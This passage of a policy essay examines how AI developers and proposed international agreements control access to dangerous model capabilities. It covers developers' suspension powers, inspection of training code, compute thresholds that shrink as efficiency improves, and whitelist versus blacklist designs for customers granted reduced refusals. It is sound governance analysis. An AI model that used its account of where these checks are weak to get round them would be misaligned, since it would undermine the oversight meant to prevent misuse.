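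Companies' lists have fewer such protections. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access "in its sole discretion", and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access it has granted. A right to written reasons and an outside appeal would cost little and would reassure a laboratory whose research depends on the model.

### Secrets exposed by inspections

Under the draft agreement, developers would show inspectors all their training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and a log would record who looked at what. But the agreement's technical body could demand copies of the model during and after training, and would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A developer could reasonably worry that a rival would learn its methods.

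Scher proposes automated reviewers that read the code and report only whether it breaks a rule. The sealed computers in Cankaya's design would do the same for samples of recorded work. Both limit the information that leaves the building, but a check for splitting needs a project's whole history in one place, which would be a better target for spies. Reviewing one project at a time and erasing the copy of its history afterwards would reduce this risk.

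### Lists that age

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Partly for this reason, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Under their agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. *Article VIII* of a related draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, sets up a division that can redefine restricted research and move it between "controlled" and "banned".

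A whitelist handles new methods better than a blacklist, because anything unfamiliar stays forbidden until somebody approves it. But its failures are harder to notice when an approved item changes. Anthropic's cyber programme extends to new models as they appear, so a customer approved for one model may later use a stronger one. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and Daybreak Blue customers don't automatically get reduced refusals on its newest general models. OpenAI's approach creates more paperwork but is safer, because permissions that are harmless with one model can be dangerous with a stronger one.

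The closure can grow even if the list doesn't change, because it also depends on what users can do for themselves. As free models improve, a dishonest chemist needs fewer answers from the restricted model and gets better at combining them. The provider should therefore repeat its tests with the best free model available whenever it renews a project.
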